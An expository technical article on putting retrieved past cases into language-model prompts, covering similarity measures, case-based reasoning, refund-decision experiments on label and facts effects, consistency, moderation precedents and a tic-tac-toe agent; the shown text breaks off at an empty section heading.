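# Retrieving Similar Past Cases for Language-Model Decisions: Accuracy, Consistency and Failures

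## How past cases are stored, retrieved and put into a prompt

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, each fragment depending on the text before it. The prompt is the text that a user or another program supplies at the start. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and ordinary use does not change them. So a model can take account of something that happened last week only if it is in the prompt.

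A case is a stored record of a past situation, the decision or action that a person or program took and, usually, the outcome. When a new decision comes up, a program searches the collection of cases, called the experience store, for the few most similar to the present situation and copies them into the language model's prompt. For a refund decision, the prompt might include three earlier complaints about a faulty shower, with the ruling on each. For a heating controller, it might include three earlier cold mornings, with the valve settings and the room temperatures that followed. Developers hope that the model will then be right more often and treat similar situations alike.

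People often describe putting retrieved cases into a prompt as giving the model prior knowledge, meaning evidence it receives before it makes a decision. This differs from a Bayesian prior, which is a probability distribution over hypotheses that is updated with new data by a fixed rule. These systems don't specify such a distribution, and nothing forces the model to weight a retrieved case as probability theory would.

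### From a record to a decision

Records vary considerably in size. Chari, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *MINDSTORES*, built a planning agent for the video game Minecraft. Each of its records describes the state of the surroundings, the task, the plan and the outcome in plain English. In one illustration, the agent plans to mine iron with a wooden pickaxe, finds from its records that this fails, and adds a step to make a stone pickaxe first. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use records made up of a short fact sheet and a one-line ruling, APPROVE or DENY, which is the case's label. In other work, a label may be success or failure. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, store longer records called trajectories, each containing the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at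 a task.

To compare situations, the program passes part of each case through an encoder, typically a smaller neural network that turns text into a vector, or list of numbers (768 of them in *MINDSTORES*). A good encoder gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The part of the case used for comparison is called the retrieval key. Sensor readings are already numbers, so they can serve as a key without an encoder. The choice of key deserves more care than it usually gets, because whatever the key omits cannot affect which cases the program retrieves. Ferraz and colleagues match on the task description when they retrieve once at the start of a task, and on the whole sequence of events when they retrieve at every step.

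The program runs the present situation through the same encoder, scores the result against every stored key and keeps the k best matches, where the developer chooses k. Chari and colleagues tried values from 1 to 20 and settled on 5. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, used four cases for an agent that queries hospital records, three for one that classifies network attacks and one for a driving agent. The Minecraft system searches a second time after the model has drafted a plan. It looks up earlier plans that resemble the draft, and if their outcomes suggest it will fail, the model revises the plan before carrying it out.

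The program now writes the k cases out as text and places them in the prompt with the present situation and the instructions. A case in that position is an in-context example: it can change the model's answer without changing its weights. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Ferraz and colleagues use, the model draws its next action *a* from a probability distribution

$$a \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid m, h)$$

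where θ stands for the weights, *h* for the task and everything that has happened in it so far, and *m* for the block of retrieved cases. Retrieval acts on the decision only through *m*. With *m* empty, the same formula describes the model working without cases.

For a refund request, the process may end after one call to the model. Driving a car or heating a building requires closed-loop control, a series of decisions in which each action changes the situation for the next. The developer must then choose whether to retrieve cases once at the start or search again as the situation changes. A new search can find cases that suit the current stage, but it also replaces the cases in the prompt that earlier actions relied on.

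Finally, after the action, the system may add the new situation, action and outcome to the store, as the Minecraft agent does. Ferraz and colleagues keep their store read-only. Xiong and colleagues treat the choice as a rule that returns 1 to keep the record or 0 to discard it, and use a second rule to delete old records. These rules matter because a model's output tends to resemble the stored output of a retrieved case when the two inputs are similar, which Xiong and colleagues call experience-following.

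### Documents, lessons and training

Several related techniques use many of the same components. One is ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches passages from documents so that the model can answer a factual question. The search may be identical, but a document such as a refund policy states what should happen, while a past ruling shows what a clerk did in a case whose facts differed at least slightly from the present one, and the clerk may have been wrong.

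A system can also condense experience before storing it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes raw experience, meaning detailed traces of observations, actions and rewards, from condensed experience, meaning summaries such as rules of thumb or causal lessons. A record of the morning when the room was four degrees too cold and opening the valve 40% worked is a raw case. "Open the valve 10% for every degree the room is too cold" is a condensed lesson. The lesson is shorter and, if whoever wrote it generalised correctly, also covers mornings that nobody has recorded. The raw case records only what happened on one morning, so the model has to generalise from it.

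The third route is to train the model on past cases. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, changes its weights, so the effect persists when the cases are no longer in the prompt. The effect of one bad record is hard to undo after fine-tuning, whereas anyone with access to an experience store can delete the record to keep it out of future prompts. A developer can also combine the approaches by training a model specifically to use retrieved cases.

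### Cosine similarity and a heating valve

The usual score for comparing two keys is cosine similarity. For a query vector **q** and a stored key **c**,

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{c}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An alternative is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the vectors' endpoints, where a smaller number means a closer match.

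An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a heating controller describes each situation by two numbers, the degrees by which the temperature is below target indoors and outdoors. The correct valve opening is 10% for each degree indoors, regardless of the outdoor figure, but the controller has not been given this rule. The current situation is (3, 4), which needs an opening of 30%, and the controller has two stored cases. In case A, the readings were (6, 8) and the valve was correctly set to 60%. In case B, the readings were (4, 3) and the valve was correctly set to 40%.

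For case A, the numerator is 3×6 + 4×8 = 50 and the vector lengths are 5 and 10, so the cosine is 50/50 = 1.0. For case B, the numerator is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Cosine similarity therefore ranks case A first. Straight-line distance ranks case B first, with a distance of √2 (about 1.41) compared with 5 for case A.

| Case | Readings | Valve opening | Cosine with (3, 4) | Distance from (3, 4) | Error if copied |
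|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 8) | 60% | 1.00 | 5.00 | 30 points |
| B | (4, 3) | 40% | 0.96 | 1.41 | 10 points |

The past case with the highest cosine similarity has the worse action, so a controller that retrieves only that case and copies its action opens the valve twice as far as it should.

The reason is that cosine similarity depends only on direction. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, uses an invented set of text vectors to show that multiplying one of them by five leaves its cosine with the others unchanged. This is useful when the pattern of features matters and the overall scale does not, but harmful when magnitude carries meaning. In the heating example, the right decision depends entirely on the size of the indoor shortfall. Kulkarni also shows that for vectors of length one the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so distance and cosine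 similarity then rank cases identically. Rescaling the heating readings to length one would therefore not help, because it would turn both the query and case A into (0.6, 0.8) and make them indistinguishable.

Switching to Euclidean distance helps here, but only by luck. A third case, C, shows why. It has readings (3, 10) and a valve opening of 30%, which is the right action for the present situation. Its cosine is about 0.94 and its distance is 6, so it ranks last on both measures. The outdoor reading makes it look dissimilar, even though that reading is irrelevant to the right action. The fault lies in the key, because no formula for comparing vectors can determine which numbers matter for the decision.

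With text the problem is harder to see, because nobody can tell what each of 768 numbers stands for. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) mathematically analysed vectors learned by simple linear models and found that cosine scores can be arbitrary. For some of these models the scores are not unique, and for others they depend on regularisation, a penalty added during training for other reasons. Steck and colleagues warn of similar hidden effects in the deep networks that encode text today, though their derivations do not carry over directly to those networks. In practice cosine retrieval often finds sensible matches, but a score of 0.96 does not guarantee that two situations call for the same action.

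The answer also depends on how the model uses the retrieved cases. Given a prompt containing both A and B, a model might calculate that each works out at 10% per degree indoors and correctly answer 30%, a figure that appears in neither case. With the same prompt, a model that averages the two cases' figures gets 50%, which is badly wrong.

### Where the method comes from

Reusing similar past cases is a much older idea than language models. Aamodt and Plaza's survey *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994) traces the field's roots to Roger Schank's work on human memory and reminding. The field's first system, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. In one of the survey's examples, a physician is reminded of a patient from two weeks earlier and reuses the diagnosis and treatment, assuming that the reminder came from important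 symptoms rather than hair colour. In another, a financial consultant recommends refusing a loan because an earlier company was in similar trouble.

Aamodt and Plaza describe case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps. The system retrieves the most similar case or cases, reuses them to propose a solution, revises the proposal by testing it in the real world or before a teacher and repairing it if it fails, and retains whatever is likely to be useful next time. Matching was already a known weak point. Aamodt and Plaza distinguish systems that compare surface features from systems that use general knowledge of the field to explain why two cases match and which features matter. Building in that knowledge took a great deal of work, and in some fields nobody could supply it.

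*Memento* (2025) describes the cycle for an agent whose language model has fixed weights: retrieve a case, reuse and revise it, evaluate, retain. Reuse and revision are now a single step, in which the model chooses an action given the situation and the case, and evaluation comes afterwards. In the 1994 cycle, revision meant testing a proposed solution and repairing it. When the model revises as it writes its answer, a bad adaptation can take effect immediately unless the developer adds a separate check, as Chari and colleagues did with their second search.

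The method's other origin is work on prompting. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, but the results depended heavily on which examples it got. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 judge whether film reviews were positive, using five random draws of examples, and accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. They then chose examples by how near they were to the question. On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 gave the exact answer 46.0% of the time with the ten nearest examples and 31.0% with the ten farthest. They used the procedure described above, with either Euclidean distance or cosine as the score.

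Another test, on a second set of film reviews, helps show what the model adds. GPT-3 averaged 87.95% accuracy with random examples and reached 91.99% with the nearest ones. A simple vote among the labels of the nearest examples, without a language model, was right 50.20% of the time, about the same as a coin toss, so GPT-3 was evidently doing more than copying the majority label. These results are old and come from a model far weaker than today's. The questions also had fixed answers, and no action affected the next one. But most systems that retrieve past cases still start from the same basic method of embedding the cases and taking the nearest.

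### Accuracy, and the baseline without memory

Accuracy means different things in different tasks, such as the share of rulings that agree with the policy, the share of drives without a collision, or how close a room stays to its target temperature. Whatever the measure, the most important comparison is with the no-memory baseline, which is the same model on the same task with no retrieved cases in its prompt. Comparing memory methods only with each other can hide whether they reduce accuracy. *XferAgent* (2026) tested the model GPT-5.6 Luna on GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. The model answered 48.17% correctly without memory and 52.16% with the paper's new method. Every competing memory method scored below the no-memory baseline, the best of them by less than a point.

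Baselines also need close reading, because a prompt without retrieved cases may still contain other text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, keep the same human-written example in the prompt under every condition, so their agent has an example to follow even without retrieved memory. Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, also test the driving model with irrelevant filler of the same length as the retrieved cases, because any extra text in a prompt can shift a model's behaviour. If the model does as well with filler as with the cases, the content of the cases does not explain any improvement.

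Negative transfer is worse performance with retrieved cases than without them. Li and colleagues apply the term to single tasks, where the same agent succeeds without retrieved memory and fails with it in the prompt. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) uses the same test to identify failures of programming agents. Retrieval can cause negative transfer on some tasks and still raise the overall average, for example if it makes twenty failing tasks succeed and ten successful ones fail.

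### Three senses of consistency

Consistency, in its simplest sense, means giving the same answer to the same input. Language models usually choose their words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Yao and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a refund request from a guest whose hot water ran out ten minutes into a shower. Without any past cases, the model approved the request in three of six identical attempts.

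Repeated runs of a control task are a harder test, because a small difference early on changes every situation that follows. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give a formula for whether an agent succeeds or fails reliably. Run each of *T* tasks several times and let *sᵢ* be the share of successful runs on task *i*. Rearranged into an equivalent form, their score is

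$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[\,1 - 4\,s_i\,(1 - s_i)\,\bigr]$$

A task contributes 1 to the score if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds in half of the runs, and 0.64 if it succeeds in nine out of ten. Because constant failure scores as high as constant success, the score has to be read alongside accuracy. A retrieved case with the wrong answer could make an inconsistent model wrong every time, and the score would rise. Rabanser and colleagues also compare the sequences of actions across runs, since two runs can reach the same result through quite different steps.

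Consistency across experience stores is the kind that studies most often leave untested. It means that results hold up when the model and task stay the same but the store is filled with a different, equally legitimate sample of past cases. Jia and Li tested this in simulated driving with ten separate stores, each built from eight practice episodes. They ran the model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. A system like this can therefore look very steady over repeated runs even though its behaviour depends on which eight episodes went into the store. Liu and colleagues found an early sign of this dependence when results varied between random sets of examples.

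### How retrieved cases can mislead

Five failures recur in the experiments, and several can occur together.

- A wrong label: the decision or outcome on record was mistaken from the start.
- A stale case: the record was right when somebody stored it but no longer fits the present rules, facts or commands, as when Li and colleagues gave an agent old trajectories containing commands in a form that the current task did not use.
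- A mismatched case: the past situation looks like the present one but calls for a different action. In an example from *STRATA* (2026), an agent retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking goal that ran in the opposite direction, followed it word for word and failed a task that an agent without memory could solve.
- Over-reliance: the model follows a case although the written policy or the facts in front of it point elsewhere.
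- Ignoring a useful case: the right experience is in the prompt and makes no difference. Zhao and colleagues found that agents depended on raw trajectories but often disregarded or misread condensed lessons, even when those lessons were the only experience they had.

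## Refund and warranty decisions with past rulings in the prompt

A refund desk has a written policy and a record of its clerks' past decisions. When a program copies a few of those rulings into a language model's prompt, it adds both the facts of the earlier requests and the recorded decisions. A comparison with the no-memory baseline can show that the rulings changed the model's answers, but not whether the facts or the decisions caused the change. The operator needs to know which it was in order to choose between auditing the records for wrong decisions and selecting different cases because the facts were misleading. Yao and colleagues separated the two by changing one and holding the other fixed.

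The team paraphrased nine public policies into five or six numbered criteria each. The policies included Airbnb's refund rules, Apple's warranty, Allianz travel insurance and the US tax authority's rules for waiving penalties. The team then wrote 310 requests, had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide each one four times without past cases, and kept the 65 that it approved one to three times. These are meant to be close calls, where a past ruling can most easily change the decision. But four trials are weak evidence that a request is a close call. When the team ran 34 more decisions on each request, the approval rate stayed between 25% and 75% for only 24 of the 65. A close call for DeepSeek may also be an easy decision for another model.

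Each request then got six near-copies, which repeat its fact sheet with one to five fields changed. Under the policy, three should be approved (the approve-side cases) and three denied (the deny-side cases). The prompt contains the criteria, the request and the three near-copies from one side, all labeled APPROVE, all labeled DENY or all unlabeled. The instructions are to apply the written criteria to the verified facts, and the model returns a decision and a one-sentence explanation in a single call. The experiment therefore leaves out the clerk who might catch a bad ruling, and it does not reuse bad rulings as past cases for later requests.

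### The hot-water request

A guest books an Airbnb apartment for five nights and finds that the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reports this on the first day with a video, and the host replies that the tank is small and refills in an hour. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences, so a clerk could defend approving or denying the request. Without past cases in the prompt, DeepSeek approved it in three of six attempts.

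The deny-side cases describe the same stay with weaker complaints: a shower head that sprays slightly to one side, hot water that ran out because the guests left the tap on for an hour, and a report that arrived three weeks after checkout with no evidence. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six decisions when these cases were labeled DENY, and in all six when they were labeled APPROVE. The request and the policy were the same in every decision.

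Labels are only part of the explanation. When Yao and colleagues removed them, DeepSeek still approved all six requests when they appeared beside weak complaints. It approved none beside the approve-side cases, in which the host cancelled the day before check-in, or the guest had no hot water for the whole winter stay or no running water at all. In its sampled explanations, DeepSeek cited the policy both times. It described ten minutes of hot water as an amenity that did not function when the neighbouring cases were weak, and as a minor inconvenience when they were severe. Each explanation is sensible on its own, so an auditor who saw only one could not tell from it that the neighbouring cases had determined the decision.

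### Computing the label effect and the facts contrast

The pattern holds across all 65 requests, which is stronger evidence than six decisions on one request. Each figure below is DeepSeek's approval rate over 390 decisions, six for each request. With no past cases in the prompt, the rate was 51.5%.

| Cases shown | With DENY labels | With no labels | With APPROVE labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve-side | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
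| Deny-side | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

The label effect, *L*, is the change in the approval rate when the same cases carry APPROVE labels instead of DENY labels, averaged over the two rows:

$$L = \frac{(40.0 - 6.4) + (76.7 - 32.1)}{2} = \frac{33.6 + 44.6}{2} = +39.1 \text{ points}$$

The facts contrast, *F*, is the change when approve-side cases replace deny-side cases and neither set has labels:

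$$F = 34.6 - 58.5 = -23.9 \text{ points}$$

Yao and colleagues calculate −23.8 from unrounded rates. Their 95% intervals run from 28.7 to 49.0 for *L* and from −37.0 to −12.5 for *F*. *L* was positive and *F* was negative in all nine policies, so DeepSeek's decisions moved towards the labels and away from the direction of the facts.

With correct labels, the two effects largely cancel. Approve-side cases labelled APPROVE gave 40.0% approval and deny-side cases labelled DENY gave 32.1%, a gap of 8 points. With wrong labels, the effects add up and the gap in approval rates grows to 70 points (76.7% against 6.4%). An operator who tested only correctly labelled records might conclude that past cases hardly affect the model, and discover the larger effect after a clerk had filed some wrong rulings.

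The label effect persisted across several changes of set-up. It was 53.7 points on six invented organisations, whose rules no model could have seen in training, and it stayed above 40 points whether the cases appeared as a user's message, the model's own earlier message or the output of a lookup tool. It was also not confined to close calls, since it was about as large on the 41 requests that turned out not to be close calls (41.5 points) as on the 24 that were (35.1 points).

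### Seven models

The team repeated the test on three Claude models from Anthropic and three GPT models from OpenAI, one small, one medium and one large from each company. They also used a second set of near-copies, the same-rule set, which changes only what makes the request a close call. In the original set, an approve-side case is often decided by a different criterion from the one in doubt, such as the host's cancellation in the hot-water example. In the table, an asterisk marks an effect whose 95% interval excludes zero.

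| Model | *L*, original | *L*, same-rule | *F*, original | *F*, same-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1* | +51.9* | −23.8* | −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2* | +31.3* | −22.1* | −13.3* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | +11.0* | +23.1* | −27.2* | −31.3* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0* | −40.5* |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3* | +36.4* | −19.5* | −30.3* |
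| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8* | −25.1* |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | −3.1 | −7.9* | −27.2* | −41.0* |

Four models follow the labels. For Opus, Terra and Sol, Yao and colleagues detected no positive label effect, and with the same-rule cases Sol's decisions moved slightly away from the labels. Even when the average effect is near zero, the label on someone else's case may matter to a particular guest. With the same-rule cases, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approval rate on 11 requests and lowered it on 20.

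The large models in the table look better at ignoring bad records, but capability may not be the only reason. Models within a family also differ in other ways, and the middle-sized Sonnet follows labels while the middle-sized Terra does not. Written reasoning before the answer may account for some of the differences. On the invented policies, switching it on reduced DeepSeek's label effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points. It can't account for all of them, since Haiku and Luna also ran with a medium reasoning setting and still followed the labels.

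The facts contrast is far more uniform. It is negative in all six Claude and GPT models with both sets of cases. With the same-rule cases, it is largest in Opus and Sol, the two large models that do not follow the labels. Removing the decisions from the records as a precaution would leave this effect in place.

### Why do stronger cases make approval less likely?

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for why including cases that deserve approval lowered approval. The first is discriminative inference, in which the model compares the request with those cases and looks for what the request lacks. For example, if a guest in one of those cases had no hot water for the whole stay and the current guest had it for ten minutes at a time, the model counts the difference against the current claim, whether or not the policy requires a total failure. The second is contrast bias, in which the strong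 cases raise the standard a request has to meet, much as a decent essay looks worse after an excellent one.

Contrast bias has been observed in language models before. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) tested how language models grade documents for relevance to a search. In one set-up, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave higher grades after a run of poor documents in nine of ten topics. LLaMa2-70B showed the opposite tendency in five topics, so the bias is not universal among language models.

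The approval data do not show whether the cause is a raised bar or discriminative inference. DeepSeek's facts contrast was −24.6 points on requests that human judges would approve and −25.0 on those they would deny. Either explanation would produce similar shifts in both groups, since a model that counts any missing feature against a claim would do so whether the claim is good or bad. The larger contrasts that most models showed with same-rule cases don't distinguish the two explanations either, because a near-copy that differs only on the disputed point sharpens both the comparison and the contrast.

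The best fix may depend on the cause. If the model is giving too much weight to differences, an instruction to check each difference against the criteria might help. If its standard has shifted, showing strong and weak cases together might work better. The controlled tests always showed three cases from the same side, so they did not test the second fix.

### Telling the model not to rely on past decisions

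Yao and colleagues tested two sentences that could be added to the instructions to reduce the effect of labels. With neither sentence, DeepSeek's label effect was 39.0 points. Warning the model that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly, and that the written criteria decide, reduced the effect to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on recorded decisions at all reduced the effect to 29.1 points. The intervals for both reductions exclude zero, but an effect of more than 20 points remained in each case. The second instruction seems to have helped less, though the two intervals overlap too much to rank the reductions.

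Changing the cases had a much larger effect. When the team replaced a request's own near-copies with those of a randomly chosen different request under the same policy, the label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, with an interval that includes zero. The facts contrast shrank from −30.3 to −16.7 but remained detectable. Most of the label effect therefore depends on the cases closely resembling the request, so the better a retrieval system is at finding near-copies, the more damage a wrong label on one of them can do.

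### Wrong labels in a searchable store

After choosing the cases by hand in earlier tests, the experimenters put all 780 near-copies into one store and had BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, fetch the three best matches for each request. For 61 of the 65 requests, all three were near-copies of that request. DeepSeek's label effect reached 71.0 points, and it was still 25.1 points when they removed each request's own near-copies from the store.

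Comparing all-APPROVE with all-DENY is a severe test. Yao and colleagues also compared a store of correctly labelled cases with the same store after flipping every label. DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the flipped labels, or 15.6 points when near-copies of the request were excluded. The shift is smaller than the 71.0 points between all-APPROVE and all-DENY because the three retrieved cases can carry different labels. Flipping them then only turns a two-to-one majority for one label into a two-to-one majority for the other. For Opus and Sol, the team detected no shift towards the flipped labels.

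Few real archives hold six near-copies of each incoming request, and even fewer have every label wrong. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) reports tests with lower error rates, using models built to sort texts into categories. Given a passage and a fixed set of answers, such a model assigns a probability to each answer. Correctly labelled examples, retrieved by similarity, raised the accuracy of one such model, Jev, by 7.7 points on new test items. When Bodner put plausible wrong labels on 30% of the stored examples, Jev lost 7.0 points compared with a correctly labelled store, and six other models lost 12.6 on average. At that level, Jev was no longer reliably more accurate than with no examples. With 10% wrong labels, on two of the datasets, the loss was 1.8 points and accuracy was still higher than with no examples.

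Wrong labels did the most damage where the model was unsure. Jev lost 15.5 points on items where its most probable option had a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 without examples, and 5.3 points where that probability was above 0.8. The refund experiments focused on uncertain requests, so their figures probably overstate the effect of wrong labels on a desk's whole caseload, which is presumably mostly routine.

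Bodner also varied how many of the examples in one prompt were wrong. On questions that Jev normally got right about 92% of the time, he showed three correct examples and then mislabelled one, two or all three. Accuracy fell by 2.9, 11.4 and 38.2 points respectively. A single bad record among good ones is therefore a much smaller problem than a cluster of bad records, which a clerk might create by misreading a rule for a month. Deleting examples lowered accuracy by 13.1 points less than mislabelling them did, so it is better to remove a doubtful record than to keep it.

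### Agreement with human judges

A shift in approval is not necessarily an error, so to measure accuracy, Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests from the written policy alone, without seeing any past cases, and agree on an answer. They reached APPROVE or DENY on 39. The policy does not directly decide 35 of the 40 requests, so this measures agreement with considered human opinion more than with a provably right ruling.

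When the labels on past cases matched the human answer, DeepSeek's agreement with that answer was 20.5 points higher than with no cases. When the labels contradicted it, agreement was 18.6 points lower. A system can reliably supply matching labels only if someone has already decided a nearly identical request correctly and the search finds a case that calls for the same decision as the new request. Otherwise, the search can return a nearly identical request that was correctly denied, even though the new one should be approved.

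The stronger models did worse when given correctly labeled past cases, an example of negative transfer. Without past cases, Sol matched the human answer in 94.9% of decisions. When the search supplied them, Sol's agreement fell by 15.4 points and Opus's fell by 19.7. The labels appeared sound, since the human judges agreed with the recorded direction of all 70 near-copies they examined.

Flipping those labels to the wrong answers raised Opus's agreement by 12.0 points, left Sol's about the same, and lowered DeepSeek's by 23.9. Accurate cases may have hurt Opus and Sol because, as the facts contrast shows, facts affect these models even when labels do not. This does not explain why wrong labels partly reversed the harm to Opus, and with 39 requests and three decisions on each, the size of that recovery is uncertain. The evidence that accurate cases lowered Opus's agreement is stronger, with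 an interval from −30.8 to −9.4 points, and it suggests that past cases can do more harm than good when a model already applies the policy well.

### Unanimous and wrong

The hot-water request shows how consistency can mislead. Without past cases in the prompt, DeepSeek's answers split three to three, which scores 0 on the consistency formula from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues. With the deny-side cases, it scores the maximum of 1 whether they are labeled DENY or APPROVE, but the two labels produce opposite answers, so at most one can be right.

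Repeating the decision does not expose the problem, because every repetition has the same three cases in its prompt. Suppose wrong labels raise the chance of a wrong ruling on some request to 60%. The majority of 25 repeated decisions is then wrong about 85% of the time, and with more repetitions the figure approaches 100%. Voting removes random variation between runs, but it does not remove a bias that all the runs share, and it makes the resulting ruling look more certain.

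*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for cases where a model gives equivalent wrong answers each time it is asked the same question. Models can make such errors without retrieved cases. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers from OpenAI's older model gpt-4.1, which answered hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

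Longer reasoning may not break up such errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning mode on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. With reasoning on, the models made fewer mistakes, but two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The problem is worse for refund decisions, because the only options are APPROVE and DENY, so all wrong answers to the same request are identical.

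Varying the past cases in the prompt is a better check than repeating the run. If a refund decision changes when the operator removes the labels from those cases, or replaces the three nearest cases with the next three, the policy and the facts of the request were not enough to determine it. The operator can send that request to a person.

### Earlier experiments on example labels

At first, the evidence suggested that correct labels hardly mattered. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 language models 16 worked examples each on classification and multiple-choice tasks, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance dropped by only 0 to 5 points. They concluded that examples help mostly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and what format to follow.

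Those examples were random draws from the training data. Later the same year, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, repeated the comparison with the examples nearest to each test input and found that random labels did much more harm. They used the term "copying effect" for a model's prediction being strongly biased towards the label of an example that closely resembles the input. In the most extreme test, one example was identical to the input. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gave that example's label 90.8% of the time when the label was correct and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. For the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%. DeepSeek's behaviour fits these results well, since labels on near-copies of the request it was judging moved it six times as far as labels on near-copies of another request.

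In the refund experiments, the small Claude and GPT models follow the labels and the large ones do not, which is harder to reconcile with earlier work. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels on all the examples, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". Small models kept answering as before, but large ones followed the reversed labels, and the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) later found that open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters never learned a fully reversed scheme.

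The difference in task probably explains much of this. In the reversed-label tests, the examples are the only guide to what the experimenter wants, so following them takes skill and is arguably correct. A refund prompt also contains a written policy, and the skill is in applying that policy when three records conflict with it. Training matters too. Wei and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions were less likely to follow reversed labels than the same models before tuning, and the models that decided the refund requests were all built to follow instructions.

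### When past rulings help to define the right answer

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o decide a simulated war-crimes appeal 100 times, varying the precedent in the prompt and how sympathetic the defendant appeared. The model tended to follow the precedent, and the defendant's apparent sympathy had little effect on its decisions. A lawyer would call that competent, because an appeal court's earlier ruling is a legitimate reason for a decision. Refund decisions differ because a clerk's earlier refund is at best evidence of how that clerk read the policy.

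Online communities fall in between, since their written rules are often vague and moderators fill the gaps by habit. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared rules with precedents on decisions to keep or remove comments in three Reddit forums, and on two groups' ratings of how toxic posts were. In four of the five communities, a language model matched the real decisions or ratings more often with precedents than with rules, by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points. In the fifth, the forum AmItheAsshole, the difference was not statistically significant.

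This result for past cases looks much better than those from the refund experiments, but the systems use cases differently. In Chen and Zhang's system, gpt-4-turbo-preview judged only whether each of up to 15 retrieved cases was relevant, one case at a time. A program then took the most common decision among the relevant cases, so the model never decided the new comment directly. The comparison also tested precedents against rules, but not the two together.

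Whether past cases fix the outcome or only inform it seems to matter. Chen and Zhang ran a parallel version with human participants, who selected the relevant cases and then gave their own verdict, which could differ from those cases. When the selected cases fixed the outcome, decisions were more accurate than with rules in four of the five groups. When the participants decided for themselves, the advantage disappeared in those four groups, and only AmItheAsshole showed a significant gain. A language model that reads three past rulings and then decides is closer to the second arrangement, although the study didn't test a model that way. The standard for a correct decision also differs between the forums and refunds. In the forums, it was whatever the moderators had actually done, so past decisions were direct evidence of the answer, whereas a refund policy exists partly to overrule habitual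 decisions.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tests a task closer to refund decisions, adding precedents to written rules while keeping the list of possible answers the same. Precedents generally made Jev, the model from Bodner's tests, better at identifying which rule a post had broken, if any. The results for Laya, a second model of the same type, were less consistent. Precedents often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

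## Board games and exam questions that come up again

Retrieved cases should be more likely to help in tic-tac-toe than in most tasks, because the same positions come up game after game and a short program can work out which moves are best. A refund desk, by contrast, rarely sees the same request twice, and nobody can prove that its past rulings were right.

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) describes REAPER, an agent that stores its own moves and retrieves them in later games. It runs on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. Its opponent looks ahead to the end of the game and picks at random among the best moves, so it never loses. The best possible result for REAPER is a draw, so the main score is the share of games it draws. A second score is the share of its moves that a perfect player could have made, leaving out positions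 where every legal move is equally good.

Rada and Lisý's set-up makes a gain from memory easier to see. They ran the model at medium reasoning effort because at high effort it already played close to optimally, leaving little for memory to improve. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, drew all 100 of its games against this opponent without any memory.

### What the tic-tac-toe agent stores

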